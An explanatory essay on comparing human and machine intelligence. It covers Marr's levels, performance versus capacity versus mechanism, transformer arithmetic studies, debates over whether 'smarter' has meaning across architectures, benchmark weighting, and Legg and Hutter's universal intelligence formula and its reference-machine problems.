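# Comparing human cognition with machine cognition, and the vocabulary such comparison needs

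## What is being compared: performance, capacity and mechanism

Researchers who compare human and machine cognition ask how far the abilities of computer systems correspond to those of people, and what terms could describe both. These questions are about as old as the computer. Cognitive science, the study of the mind as a system that processes information, took shape in the second half of the twentieth century. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the first digital computers inspired its early theories. For decades, cognitive scientists had little to study besides people and animals. Now they also have large language models, the systems behind chat programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models answer questions, write programs and solve mathematical problems, and people ask whether they are smarter than a human.

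That question assumes some way of setting a brain beside a language model, so a description of each comes first.

### Two architectures

Architecture here means the lasting structure by which a system processes information, as distinct from what the system has learned.

A brain consists of nerve cells, or neurons. Each neuron gathers signals from others and, when the input is strong enough, sends out a brief electrical pulse. Most neurons fire no more than a few hundred times a second, while the clock of a computer chip ticks billions of times. *Less is More* (2025) attributes this limit on speed to energy, which also restricts working memory, the number of items a person can keep in mind at once. The brain makes up for its slow neurons with a large number of connections. In his book *Vision* (1982), David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, put that number at about ten thousand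 times the number of cells, and the cells all work at the same time. Many pathways are recurrent, which means that later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. Learning changes the connections throughout life, so a brain's architecture is hard to separate clearly from what it has learned.

Nearly all language models use a design called the transformer. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and another operation reworks each list separately. The top layer produces a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the stack again.

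The weights, billions of adjustable values that act roughly like connection strengths, determine what the layers do to the numbers. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the network predicts the next token of existing text well, and further rounds favour useful or correct answers. After that, the weights mostly stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. Anything new has to reach the model through its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once. Within one run through the stack, information travels only upward, without the brain's loops. But each new token becomes part of the input, so a model that writes out intermediate steps before its answer gets some of the benefit of a loop.

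A company can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, all with the same weights and each with a different text in its context window, whereas a brain belongs to one body and has one history. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, centres his account on this difference. People have limited time (well under a million hours of experience in a life), a single brain with fixed computing power, and no way to transfer its contents directly into another. Machines need not share any of these limits. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, learned from over 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths equates to more than 5,000 years of uninterrupted speech. The comparison is a little unfair, as he partly concedes, since one can regard evolution as a long round of training whose results every human infant inherits.

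Such limits affect how a problem gets solved. Computers have found a shortest solution for every position of the Rubik's cube, never more than 20 moves, and these solutions are stored in a huge lookup table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but their methods fit into a short booklet. Who is better at the Rubik's cube depends on whether we compare the number of moves or the space needed to write down the method.

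### Marr's three levels

A cash register and a schoolchild are very different, but it makes sense to say that both add. Marr used the cash register to explain how this can be, and to argue that fully understanding such a device requires an account of it at three levels.

The computational level concerns what a device does and why. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether the shopper pays for them all at once or in two piles. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Together these conditions define addition mathematically. If a register multiplied prices instead, a single free item would bring the whole bill to zero.

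The algorithmic level concerns how the device represents the numbers and the steps it takes to reach the total. Thirty-seven can be written as 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary or XXXVII in Roman numerals, and the choice matters because multiplication, for example, is harder in Roman numerals. Cash registers usually add decimal digits from right to left, carrying as they go.

The implementation level consists of the physical parts, which are wires and transistors in the register and neurons in the child. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as the register, but in completely different material.

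Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely. He used this against a popular argument of his day, that brains work in parallel and computers serially, so that a computer could never do what a brain does. Serial against parallel, he replied, is a difference between algorithms, and a programmer can rewrite anything parallel in serial form. (The contrast has aged anyway, now that language models run on massively parallel hardware.)

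*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models. The top level, which describes the problem a system solves, is complicated for these models because the user wants a sum or a translation, while the main training objective was to predict the next token. The two goals usually agree well enough, but they can conflict. The paper reports a test in which GPT-4, now an old model, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. Counting 29 letters is no harder than counting 30, so the difference presumably arises because 30 is more common in written text and therefore easier to predict.

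### Three claims in one sentence

People say of a machine that "it does what we do", and they can mean any of three things.

1. It scores as well. This is a claim about performance: what a system does on a particular occasion, under particular test conditions.
2. It has the same capacity. A capacity is something that a system can do under suitable conditions, whether or not a given test brings it out. Much of the literature says "competence".
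3. It works the same way. This is a claim about mechanism, the internal parts and steps by which a system exercises a capacity.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows the distinction between performance and competence from linguistics and the study of infants. He points out that a person and a machine may score alike for different reasons, or score differently although their underlying competence is similar. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, distinguish behaviour from mechanism. They call an intelligence "outwardly familiar" if it acts like a human one on tasks that call for intelligence, and "inwardly familiar" if it does so by the same mechanisms.

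Multiplication shows how much these claims differ. In 12 × 34, the units give 2 × 4 = 8. The tens give 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so one writes 0 and carries 1. The hundreds give 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which is 4, so the answer is 408. Longer numbers require the same kinds of steps, but the number of intermediate results to track grows quickly. When both numbers have four digits, the answer's fourth digit from the right depends on every digit of both.

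Suppose a schoolchild and a language model both solve the same twenty multiplication problems correctly. Their performance on those problems is equal. The model may have the capacity to multiply, or the problems may have appeared in its training text, in which case it has a capacity to remember the answers. Testing it on new problems would help to decide which. A low score is just as hard to interpret. Most adults who try to multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads will fail, but most of them can do it on paper.

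*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of how much a score can depend on the scoring method. Small transformers had to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out any steps. A network trained in the ordinary way, on problems and answers alone, got less than 1% of the products right, and enlarging it from two layers to twelve did not help. It had learned the three lowest digits of the answer and the highest one, but not the four in between, so scoring each digit separately would have given it about half marks.

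The network that failed lacked the capacity to multiply, rather than having a capacity that the test hid. Its architecture was adequate, since a two-layer transformer reached 100% when researchers trained it on worked steps and then removed them a few at a time. Training without worked steps also succeeded when an added signal made the network keep track of a running sum. Failure after one kind of training is evidence about the trained system, but it isn't enough to show that the architecture can't do the task, so it would have been wrong to conclude that transformers can't multiply.

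The successful network and a person who, with paper, also gets every product right both have the capacity to multiply, at least for numbers of this length. More test scores of the same kind can't show whether they work the same way, because many procedures can produce a perfect record (philosophers call the general point multiple realizability). To find out how the network works, Bai and colleagues changed single digits of a problem and measured which digits of the output changed. They also tested whether they could read the running sum from the network's internal states.

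In the network, the first layer picks out pairs of digits, one from each number, and stores information about their products at earlier positions in the text. The second layer then retrieves the products needed for the next digit of the answer. This resembles school arithmetic, in which children multiply single digits and then combine the results by place. But the network represents the digits with a few periodic waves, which place them on the corners of a pentagonal prism, with even digits on one pentagon and odd digits on the other. As far as anyone knows, children don't represent digits this way. Whether the network and a child "work the same way" therefore depends on how detailed a description is meant. In Marr's terms, their physical implementations have nothing in common, while their algorithms overlap in outline but differ in detail.

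Other studies of arithmetic find similar mixtures, which identical final scores would conceal. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) located separate groups of artificial neurons for units, tens and hundreds in language models that do simple sums. By intervening on one group, they could change the prediction for that digit alone. Schools also teach pupils to treat these places separately. But models can learn the digits in an order quite unlike the one taught in school. The small transformers in *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) learned addition from the highest digit downward, although carrying runs the other way. When trained to multiply a long number by a single digit, they learned the units digit quickly while also working down from the highest digit.

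A model can also be made to follow the human procedure explicitly. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on the separate steps of schoolbook multiplication, such as single-digit products and adding the carry, until it can write out the whole calculation. The written steps then match a pupil's. How either the network or the pupil arrives at "7 × 8 = 56" within one of those steps remains an open question.

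Bai and colleagues note that commercial models which multiply long numbers correctly may be using an outside tool, in which case ordinary software does the multiplication and the language model's part is to call it at the right time. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for measuring AI systems against human abilities, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) prefer to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the parts and may be unable to separate them. They admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Either choice is defensible, but claims about the model alone and about the model with its tools are different, and the same score can support one without supporting the other.

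### The two theses

Sceptics hold that comparison across architectures misleads, because words like "smarter" are too crude for systems with such different patterns of strength and weakness. Chilson and Schwitzgebel understand intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. Because there are very many kinds of goal and environment, and no non-arbitrary way to weigh them against each other, they advise against judging which type of entity is "actually smarter". Others hold that comparison is sound if it specifies what the systems are being compared on and whether the comparison concerns score, capacity or mechanism. Burnell and colleagues, for example, compare people and AI systems on ten named faculties, including memory, attention and reasoning, and cite Marr for their decision to ask what a system accomplishes rather than how. *Xeno-Interpretability*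 (2026) observes of such approaches that a system can be radically non-human and still permit comparison along dimensions like planning or learning. The two positions partly agree. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that machines outdo people at some tasks and fall short at others, and the earlier Google DeepMind framework on which Burnell and colleagues build already treats intelligence as having many dimensions. It remains disputed whether a word like "memory" or "reasoning", which psychologists developed for people, refers to the same thing in a transformer, and whether many separate comparisons can ever support an overall judgement.

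## The argument that "smarter" has no meaning across architectures

Much writing about the future of AI assumes that separate comparisons add up to an overall judgement. This single-scale view holds that all intelligent systems can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who call this the linear model and reject it, discuss two influential authors in that tradition. In 1965, I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In a 2014 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".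 He described how AI would get there, starting far below the human baseline, drawing level with one person, then with all of humanity combined, and continuing to improve.

The single-scale view doesn't require machines to think as people do, or to resemble people at any stage. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant this, and compare it to climbing a mountain. Everyone who reaches the summit has passed the three-quarter mark, but not necessarily by the same path. A machine could reach the human level by being much better than people at some things and much worse at others, if these balance out. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

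### The argument and three of its defenders

The case against "smarter" has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Intelligence consists of many capacities.
2. Across architectures, these capacities do not rise and fall together.
3. No non-arbitrary weighting adds them up.
4. So there is no fact about which of two systems is smarter overall, unless one dominates the other, which means that it does at least as well on every task considered and better on some.

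The conclusion that "smarter" has no meaning across architectures follows only if the capacities don't rise and fall together and people disagree about how much weight each should get. If the capacities did rise and fall together, any one of them could stand in for the rest. If they didn't, but everyone agreed on the weights, we could add them up using those weights.

In an essay against the fear of superhuman AI, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. As a test, he asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a blue whale. Nobody has a measurement that would produce such a ranking. A squirrel, he writes, remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but is dim in other respects. Machines are uneven too, since a calculator is better than people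 at arithmetic and a search engine is better at memory.

Kelly also tries to rule out the exception for dominance. He predicts that AI systems will exceed us in many dimensions, but that "no one entity will do all we do better". His first reason is that engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. His second is that after two centuries of industry, machines as a class outrun and outlift people, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything he or she does.

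Neither reason is strong enough. Trade-offs apply when resources are fixed, but a system with more hardware and training data can improve on many dimensions at once. Even if the trade-off held, it would show only that a generalist loses to specialists. To dominate a human, a machine has to beat another generalist, whose brain has a fixed size. As for physical machines, hardly anyone has wanted a single device that runs, lifts weights and cuts metal, whereas Kelly himself notes that a system that does every kind of intellectual work is a common goal of AI researchers.

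Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a more careful version of the argument. Suppose someone tries to build the scale by listing all the types of cognitive task, weighting each, scoring a system on each, and combining the scores, perhaps with a formula that penalises gross incompetence at anything important. The system might score 3.56 on this Model X. But someone else can build an about equally plausible Model Y that yields a very different score, and nothing settles which to use. Using "human level" as the yardstick doesn't help much, because the standard keeps changing and favours whatever our species happens to be good at. Mastery of chess counted as a pinnacle of intellect until machines achieved it. People learn language easily, but they can't sense electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

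They propose replacing the ranking with degrees of similarity to us, from "familiar" to "strange". Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and AI is the strangest intelligence people have met so far. A strange intelligence may combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes within one field. One bizarre mistake is therefore poor evidence that a system is far below us. A high IQ score is equally poor evidence that it has caught up, because any known link between IQ scores and other abilities comes from studies of people.

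In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026), Tim Crane, a philosopher of mind at Central European University in Vienna, argues that "intelligent" is an evaluative term, like "rational" or "moral". He distinguishes thinking from intelligent thinking, since people can also think unintelligently. What counts as intelligent depends on context. Someone who reasons poorly in mathematics may have a sharp sense of what motivates other people, and we call that intelligence too. Crane therefore sees no hidden nature of intelligence for scientists to discover, although he accepts that there are real questions about which cognitive capacities people have. He also denies that there is a scale with a famous philosopher at the top and a bacterium at the bottom, or any such thing as Bostrom's superintelligence.

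Crane may well be right that the word is evaluative, but it doesn't follow from that alone that there is no scale. Many evaluative words allow comparison, as when we call one driver better than another. Crane also needs the earlier premise about weighting, that the standards vary with context and nothing fixes their relative importance. Moreover, Bostrom's definition concerns performance in domains of interest, so a machine could meet it whatever the word "intelligence" turns out to mean.

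### Two models, two tests

Real scores show how much depends on the weights. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of very hard questions from many academic subjects. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.0% on the exam with tools, and GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2%.

The other test consists of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The research organisation Epoch AI gave each model one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time, and required a proof written in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra solved two of the problems, or 2.9%, and Fable 5.1 solved none.

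Suppose we combine the two success rates in a weighted average, giving the exam a weight of w and the Erdős problems a weight of 1 − w. Fable 5.1 then scores 65.0w, and Astra scores 57.2w + 2.9(1 − w). The scores are equal when 7.8w = 2.9(1 − w), or when w is about 27%. Fable 5.1 leads above that weight, and Astra leads below it. With equal weights, Fable 5.1 leads 32.5 to 30.1. With a tenth of the weight on the exam, Astra leads 8.3 to 6.5.

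The choice of units also matters. Instead of raw percentages, we could express each score as a share of the better model's score. Fable 5.1 then has 1 on the exam and Astra has 0.88, while on the Erdős problems Astra has 1 and Fable 5.1 has 0. The order now flips when the exam's weight is about 89%, though neither model has changed. Solving two of the Erdős problems earns a raw score of only 3%, but it could also count as a great deal, because Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who chose them, took only problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

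The example only illustrates weighting, since two tests are far too few to rank the models. The Erdős result also depends on the budget and the date. Astra solved three more of the problems in further attempts, many with larger budgets, but Epoch AI made those attempts only with Astra. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a total of 17 of the problems had been solved, with or without AI, by the end of October 2026.

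Professionals who combine many more tests face the same problem. On Epoch AI's general index, Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 in September 2026. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, Fable 5.1 led by 65.7 to 61.2. OpenAI published the second result in the same announcement that introduced Astra as the "world's most intelligent" model. Competent people made both indexes, but the indexes rank the two systems in opposite orders. Astra's two-point lead is small, so one shouldn't make too much of the reversal. Choosing weights would be even harder if the comparison were not between two language models but between one of them and a mathematician who fails most of the exam and solves one open problem.

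### Winning at everything

If one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, it dominates the other, and no choice of non-negative weights can give it the lower total. Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses people in every intellectual activity, so it would dominate us on those activities by definition. Bostrom requires slightly less, superiority in "virtually all" domains "of interest", which limits the list to things people care about. The argument against "smarter" therefore refutes neither idea. Dismissing superintelligence requires a separate prediction that no such machine will exist. Kelly makes that prediction. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make it more cautiously, and expect people to keep some advantages for as long as the architectures differ.

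The argument does hold for the middle of the rise in machine ability that Bostrom describes. At that stage, a machine is better than people at some things and worse at others, so "human-level" has no clear meaning.

Whether one model dominates another also depends on the list of tasks. In OpenAI's tables, Astra beats its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every capability test for which both models have a score, several dozen in all, so it dominates on the list of tests OpenAI chose. It no longer dominates when tests run by Artificial Analysis (2026) are added. Astra improved on most of those, for example from 40% to 59% on a test of work at a computer's command line, but it fell by about 45 Elo points (a rating that rises and falls with wins and losses in direct comparisons) on a test of economically valuable tasks, and its presentations were rated lower than Sol's.

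If a list of abilities is long enough, almost no mind will match or beat another on every item. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), points out that humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way. If one mind could be called smarter only when it did at least as well on every ability, there would be no fact about whether a person is smarter than a chimpanzee. Most people would reject one of the argument's premises before accepting that conclusion.

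### Vague words that still mean something

Alexander's own answer is to treat intelligence like strength, a concept that can fail in close comparisons and still work well in others. We can say that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother without believing in an essence of strength, because the sentence is shorthand for many claims about weights, grip and boxing, nearly all of which are true or false together. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer, because one might win the fight and the other lift more. Likewise, Einstein is smarter than a toddler, but whether he is smarter than Beethoven is a bad question.

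More exactly, we can call one system smarter than another if it comes out ahead on every weighting that a reasonable person might defend. Where those weightings disagree, there is no fact about which system is smarter. (Philosophers call this treatment of vague words supervaluationism.) This rule is easier to satisfy than dominance, which requires every possible weighting to agree. Bostrom reasons this way when he puts the AI of 2014 below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric" of general intellectual ability.

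Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". This comes close to accepting the rule for "narrower". The comparison holds even though narrowness has as many dimensions as intelligence and they give no weights for them. Their Model X and Model Y show that a precise score like 3.56 is arbitrary, but not that every rough ordering is. Defenders of the single-scale view claim only a rough ordering.

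The sceptic can still ask who decides which weightings are reasonable. In the example of the exam and the Erdős problems, someone who thinks the exam deserves between 40% and 80% of the weight gets a clear verdict for Fable 5.1 from the raw percentages and for Astra from the rescaled ones. The rule settles lopsided cases, such as a person against a pocket calculator, but leaves open many of the cases people now argue about.

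"Healthier" is another vague word with many components. A marathon runner with mild asthma may be neither healthier nor less healthy than a neighbour who has no illness but gets out of breath on the stairs, yet both are healthier than a patient in intensive care. So vagueness alone doesn't make a comparison meaningless. But we judge health by how a body of a given kind normally works, and intelligence has no such standard. We judge a dog by what dogs can do and an oak by what oaks can do, so it would be odd to ask whether a thriving dog is healthier than a thriving oak. If "smarter" works like "healthier", it works best for comparisons within a kind, whereas the sceptic's argument is about comparisons between kinds.

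A purpose can supply the weights that the word "smarter" lacks. A translation agency cares about cost and about accuracy in its languages, and little about open problems in mathematics. Epoch AI lets users build their own variant of its index for such reasons. The choice of weights makes a visible difference. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that Anthropic's models do better on programming tests, and worse on mathematical ones, than their general scores would suggest. The sceptic can accept "better for this agency" because it doesn't claim that a model is smarter overall. But many people who ask whether AI is smarter than us also have a purpose in mind. They want to know whether it could do their job or outwit those who try to control it, so for them, choosing tasks according to human concerns is not a flaw.

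### Do abilities improve together?

In the most serious reply, Alexander disputes the premise that capacities vary independently. He says the word "strength" would be worthless if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength and neither helped anyone win a fight. He thinks "intelligence" meets the same standard, because people who do well on one kind of intellectual test tend to do well on others. In a postscript to the commentary on Kelly's essay in The New Atlantis, its author concedes this but doesn't think it weakens the case, and sees no meaningful answer to whether a dog, a crow or a chimpanzee is the most intelligent. Alexander adds that the pattern extends beyond people. Humans beat chimpanzees, cows and fish at both the verbal and the mathematical parts of a college entrance exam, and GPT-4 beat GPT-2 at both.

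His explanation is that arms and legs in one body grow strong together because they share hormones, age and training. Minds, in his account, are large networks that learn, and a bigger or better-arranged network with more training data gets better at very many things at once. For years AI researchers built in expert knowledge for each task. OpenAI instead trained one general network on a great deal of text, and it performed better. This also counts against Kelly's maxim that a mind built for everything must perform worse than specialised ones.

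Alexander's evidence, however, shows only that abilities tend to rise together within each line of development, from toddler to adult or from GPT-2 to GPT-4. To compare across architectures, he also needs to show which point on one line corresponds to which point on the other. People share a brain plan, and successive language models share a design, so common causes lift their abilities together. A person and a language model share fewer such causes. Calculators could outdo everybody at arithmetic decades before any machine could discuss a novel, and nobody took their arithmetic as a sign of how well they would discuss one.

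The animal cases help him somewhat, since species differ a good deal and he can still point to a rough order that follows the number of neurons. But he excludes abilities for which evolution has specialised an animal, such as navigation in birds, and enough exclusions of that kind can make any set of scores line up. His forecast for AI is modest. He expects a large enough network to be smarter than humans in enough ways, though not all, that the comparison between humans and chimpanzees will feel apt. Nearly all reasonable weightings would agree on such a case, and it requires no exact match between the two lines.

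### Realists and pluralists

Part of the dispute concerns what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two ends of a spectrum of views. Realists believe that one universal computational process makes up intelligence in every system, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how well they approximate it. Pluralists reject all three claims and hold that intelligence consists of several processes with no common measure, each intelligible only in the setting that shaped it. A realist would say that X is more intelligent than Y, a researcher in the middle would say that X is more intelligent at task T, and a pluralist would call the comparison a category error.

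Realists and pluralists disagree even about whether desert ants and people solve the same problem. A desert ant finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking how far it has gone and in which direction. This method would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks are the better guide. A realist holds that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty, in different ways. A pluralist replies that observers impose the description "path planning", and that ants and people have different problems because they are different agents in different surroundings.

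The pluralist's claim that different architectures cannot do the same task is much stronger than the argument about weights, which accepts that they can and denies only that results from different tasks can be combined into one overall score. If the pluralist is right, we cannot compare two systems even by their scores on the same test, so we also cannot say that one dominates the other by doing at least as well on every task and better on some. The claim has some appeal when applied to ants, but it is much harder to maintain for a proof in Lean, because the checking program accepts or rejects the proof regardless of who or what wrote it.

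Pluralism also has a drawback. As Oldenburg and colleagues point out, if every strategy that helps a creature cope with its surroundings counts as intelligence, then every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that other properties would then be more useful, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents, or how efficient or innovative it is compared with them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid most of this problem by allowing degrees. On their account, a system's intelligence is more general if it can handle a broader range of goals and environments. But this again allows two systems to be compared when one's range clearly contains the other's.

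A ranking also does not require the universal process that realists believe in. Alexander ranks Einstein above the toddler based only on correlations, without believing that intelligence has an essence. Some realists also offer a mathematical formula that they claim supplies the weights.

In practice, the word doesn't seem to have lost its meaning, at least among researchers. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) collected complete answers from 303 researchers, in fields from language technology to neuroscience, between November 2024 and January 2025. Asked which criteria belong to their notion of intelligence, 86% chose generalisation (coping with new types of data and situations), 83% chose adaptability and 83% chose reasoning. These choices hardly varied with field or career stage. The sample leans towards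 academics in Europe and North America who were interested enough to respond, and many people gave up after the opening questions about themselves, possibly because they found it hard to say what they meant by "intelligence".

The respondents agreed on criteria for intelligence but not on which systems met them. Only 29% called the language models of the time intelligent. The figure was 56% among students, while 77% of senior researchers disagreed that the models were intelligent. The groups may have weighted the same criteria differently or held different beliefs about what the models could do, and the survey results don't show which. When asked about a list of animals and machines, more respondents called ants intelligent than called language models intelligent, and amoebas came just behind the models. The respondents can't have been judging by the number of useful tasks a system performs.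 Language models have improved a great deal since then, so these judgments may be out of date. The survey also found that 62% of respondents thought no existing test adequately measures intelligence.

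## Measures of intelligence meant for any system

The argument against "smarter" assumes that nobody can weight different tasks without being arbitrary. Some theorists have tried to derive the weights from mathematics, with no reference to people. The best-known attempt is *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). It condenses definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into one, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then expresses that definition as a formula.

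### Legg and Hutter's formula

An agent, in this setting, is anything that receives signals from an environment and responds with actions. The signals include observations and a reward, which is a number measuring how well the agent is doing. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player repeatedly guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, sees the coins land, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess. The player could be a program or a person pressing keys, because the score doesn't depend on the player's internal workings.

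That score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses an action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
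- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The usual name for it is Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each additional bit of program halves it, so simple environments count most.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58 for k = 5. Legg and Hutter take the preference for 10 as a sign that using the razor well is part of intelligence, and they choose weights so that an agent that uses it will usually score higher.

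*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The appeal does seem to have a gap, because the razor is advice about what to believe when several hypotheses fit. It doesn't follow that success in a simple environment should count for more than success in a complicated one, unless an agent is also more likely to meet simple environments. In *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, McCane (2026) worries instead that the formula takes rewards as given, so someone outside it must first decide what counts as success.

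The formula ranks simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the senses, so they wonder whether some learning algorithms might compare well with humans.

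Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a practical test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. A tester could approximate the score by trying an agent on a sample of environments.

### The machine that fixes the weights

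The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. A very short program can describe chess on a machine that has the rules built in, while other machines need a long one. Defining K therefore requires choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. On one reference machine, K is 1 for A and 3 for B, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. On another machine, the two values of K are swapped.

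| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score on the first machine | Score on the second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent p | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4625 | 0.1625 |
| Agent q | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2125 | 0.475 |

Agent p scores more than twice as high as agent q on the first machine, but q scores almost three times as high as p on the second, although neither agent's behavior changes.

People who use program length to measure complexity usually defend it with the invariance theorem. Any reference machine can run a translator for any other, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of the translator, whatever the program describes. This hardly matters for a long file, but it can matter a great deal in Legg and Hutter's formula because K is in the exponent. The two-bit difference in the example changes each weight by a factor of four, and a translator of 100 bits could change a weight by a factor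 of 2^100. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that switching machines can change which of two agents scores higher.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how much the score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They study AIXI, an idealised agent designed by Hutter that gets the highest possible score under the formula. (It can't exist as a program, since it would have to compute K.) AIXI is guaranteed this score when the same machine defines both the agent and the score, but Leike and Hutter prove that it can score close to 0 when a different machine defines the score. Their proof uses an environment in which AIXI's first action, whatever it is, leads to zero reward forever and every other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. If the machine that defines the score puts nearly all the weight on this environment, AIXI scores close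 to 0, while any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1.

Conversely, for any policy that a computer could carry out, even doing nothing, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" machine. This machine gives a large weight to an environment that seems ordinary while the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. An AIXI based on this machine keeps to the policy unless it expects almost no reward from it, so it never learns that deviating would not really end its rewards. When intelligence is measured using the machine built for doing nothing, that policy scores almost as high as any agent can.

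The invariance theorem works for prediction but doesn't fix the intelligence measure. A program that only predicts a sequence receives the next symbol whether or not its prediction was correct, so a bad starting assumption causes only a limited number of errors. An agent that must act receives only the results of the actions it tries, so a bad starting assumption can stop it from ever trying the right one.

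Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent dominates any other over the set of all computable environments, because wherever two agents first act differently, some environment rewards one and punishes the other. The argument against "smarter" makes an exception for dominance, but that exception can apply only if someone first restricts the set of environments, for instance to those that people care about.

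Defenders of the measure can reply that these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter suggested using only simple reference machines. They expected that switching between simple machines would make only a minor difference for highly capable agents, and they found the ranking of their own basic agents fairly stable under natural choices of machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their constructions are unnatural, and give the example of one that has no short programs.

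The reply would be strong if somebody could say which machines are natural. In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to do so by considering how easily each machine can simulate the others. He looked for a stable distribution that would favour the simplest machines, but no such distribution exists. One could instead require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then the choice of that machine needs justification. This requirement may also fail to exclude the problematic machines. A dogmatic machine, on which AIXI follows a prescribed policy unless it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward, needs at most ten extra bits to imitate an ordinary one.

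The claim that one agent scores higher than another is easier to defend if it holds on every simple machine that anyone has proposed, because the choice of machine then hardly matters. The table-keeping program probably scores higher than Deep Blue on all of them, but nobody has shown a similar result for a person and a language model.

### Letting environments vote

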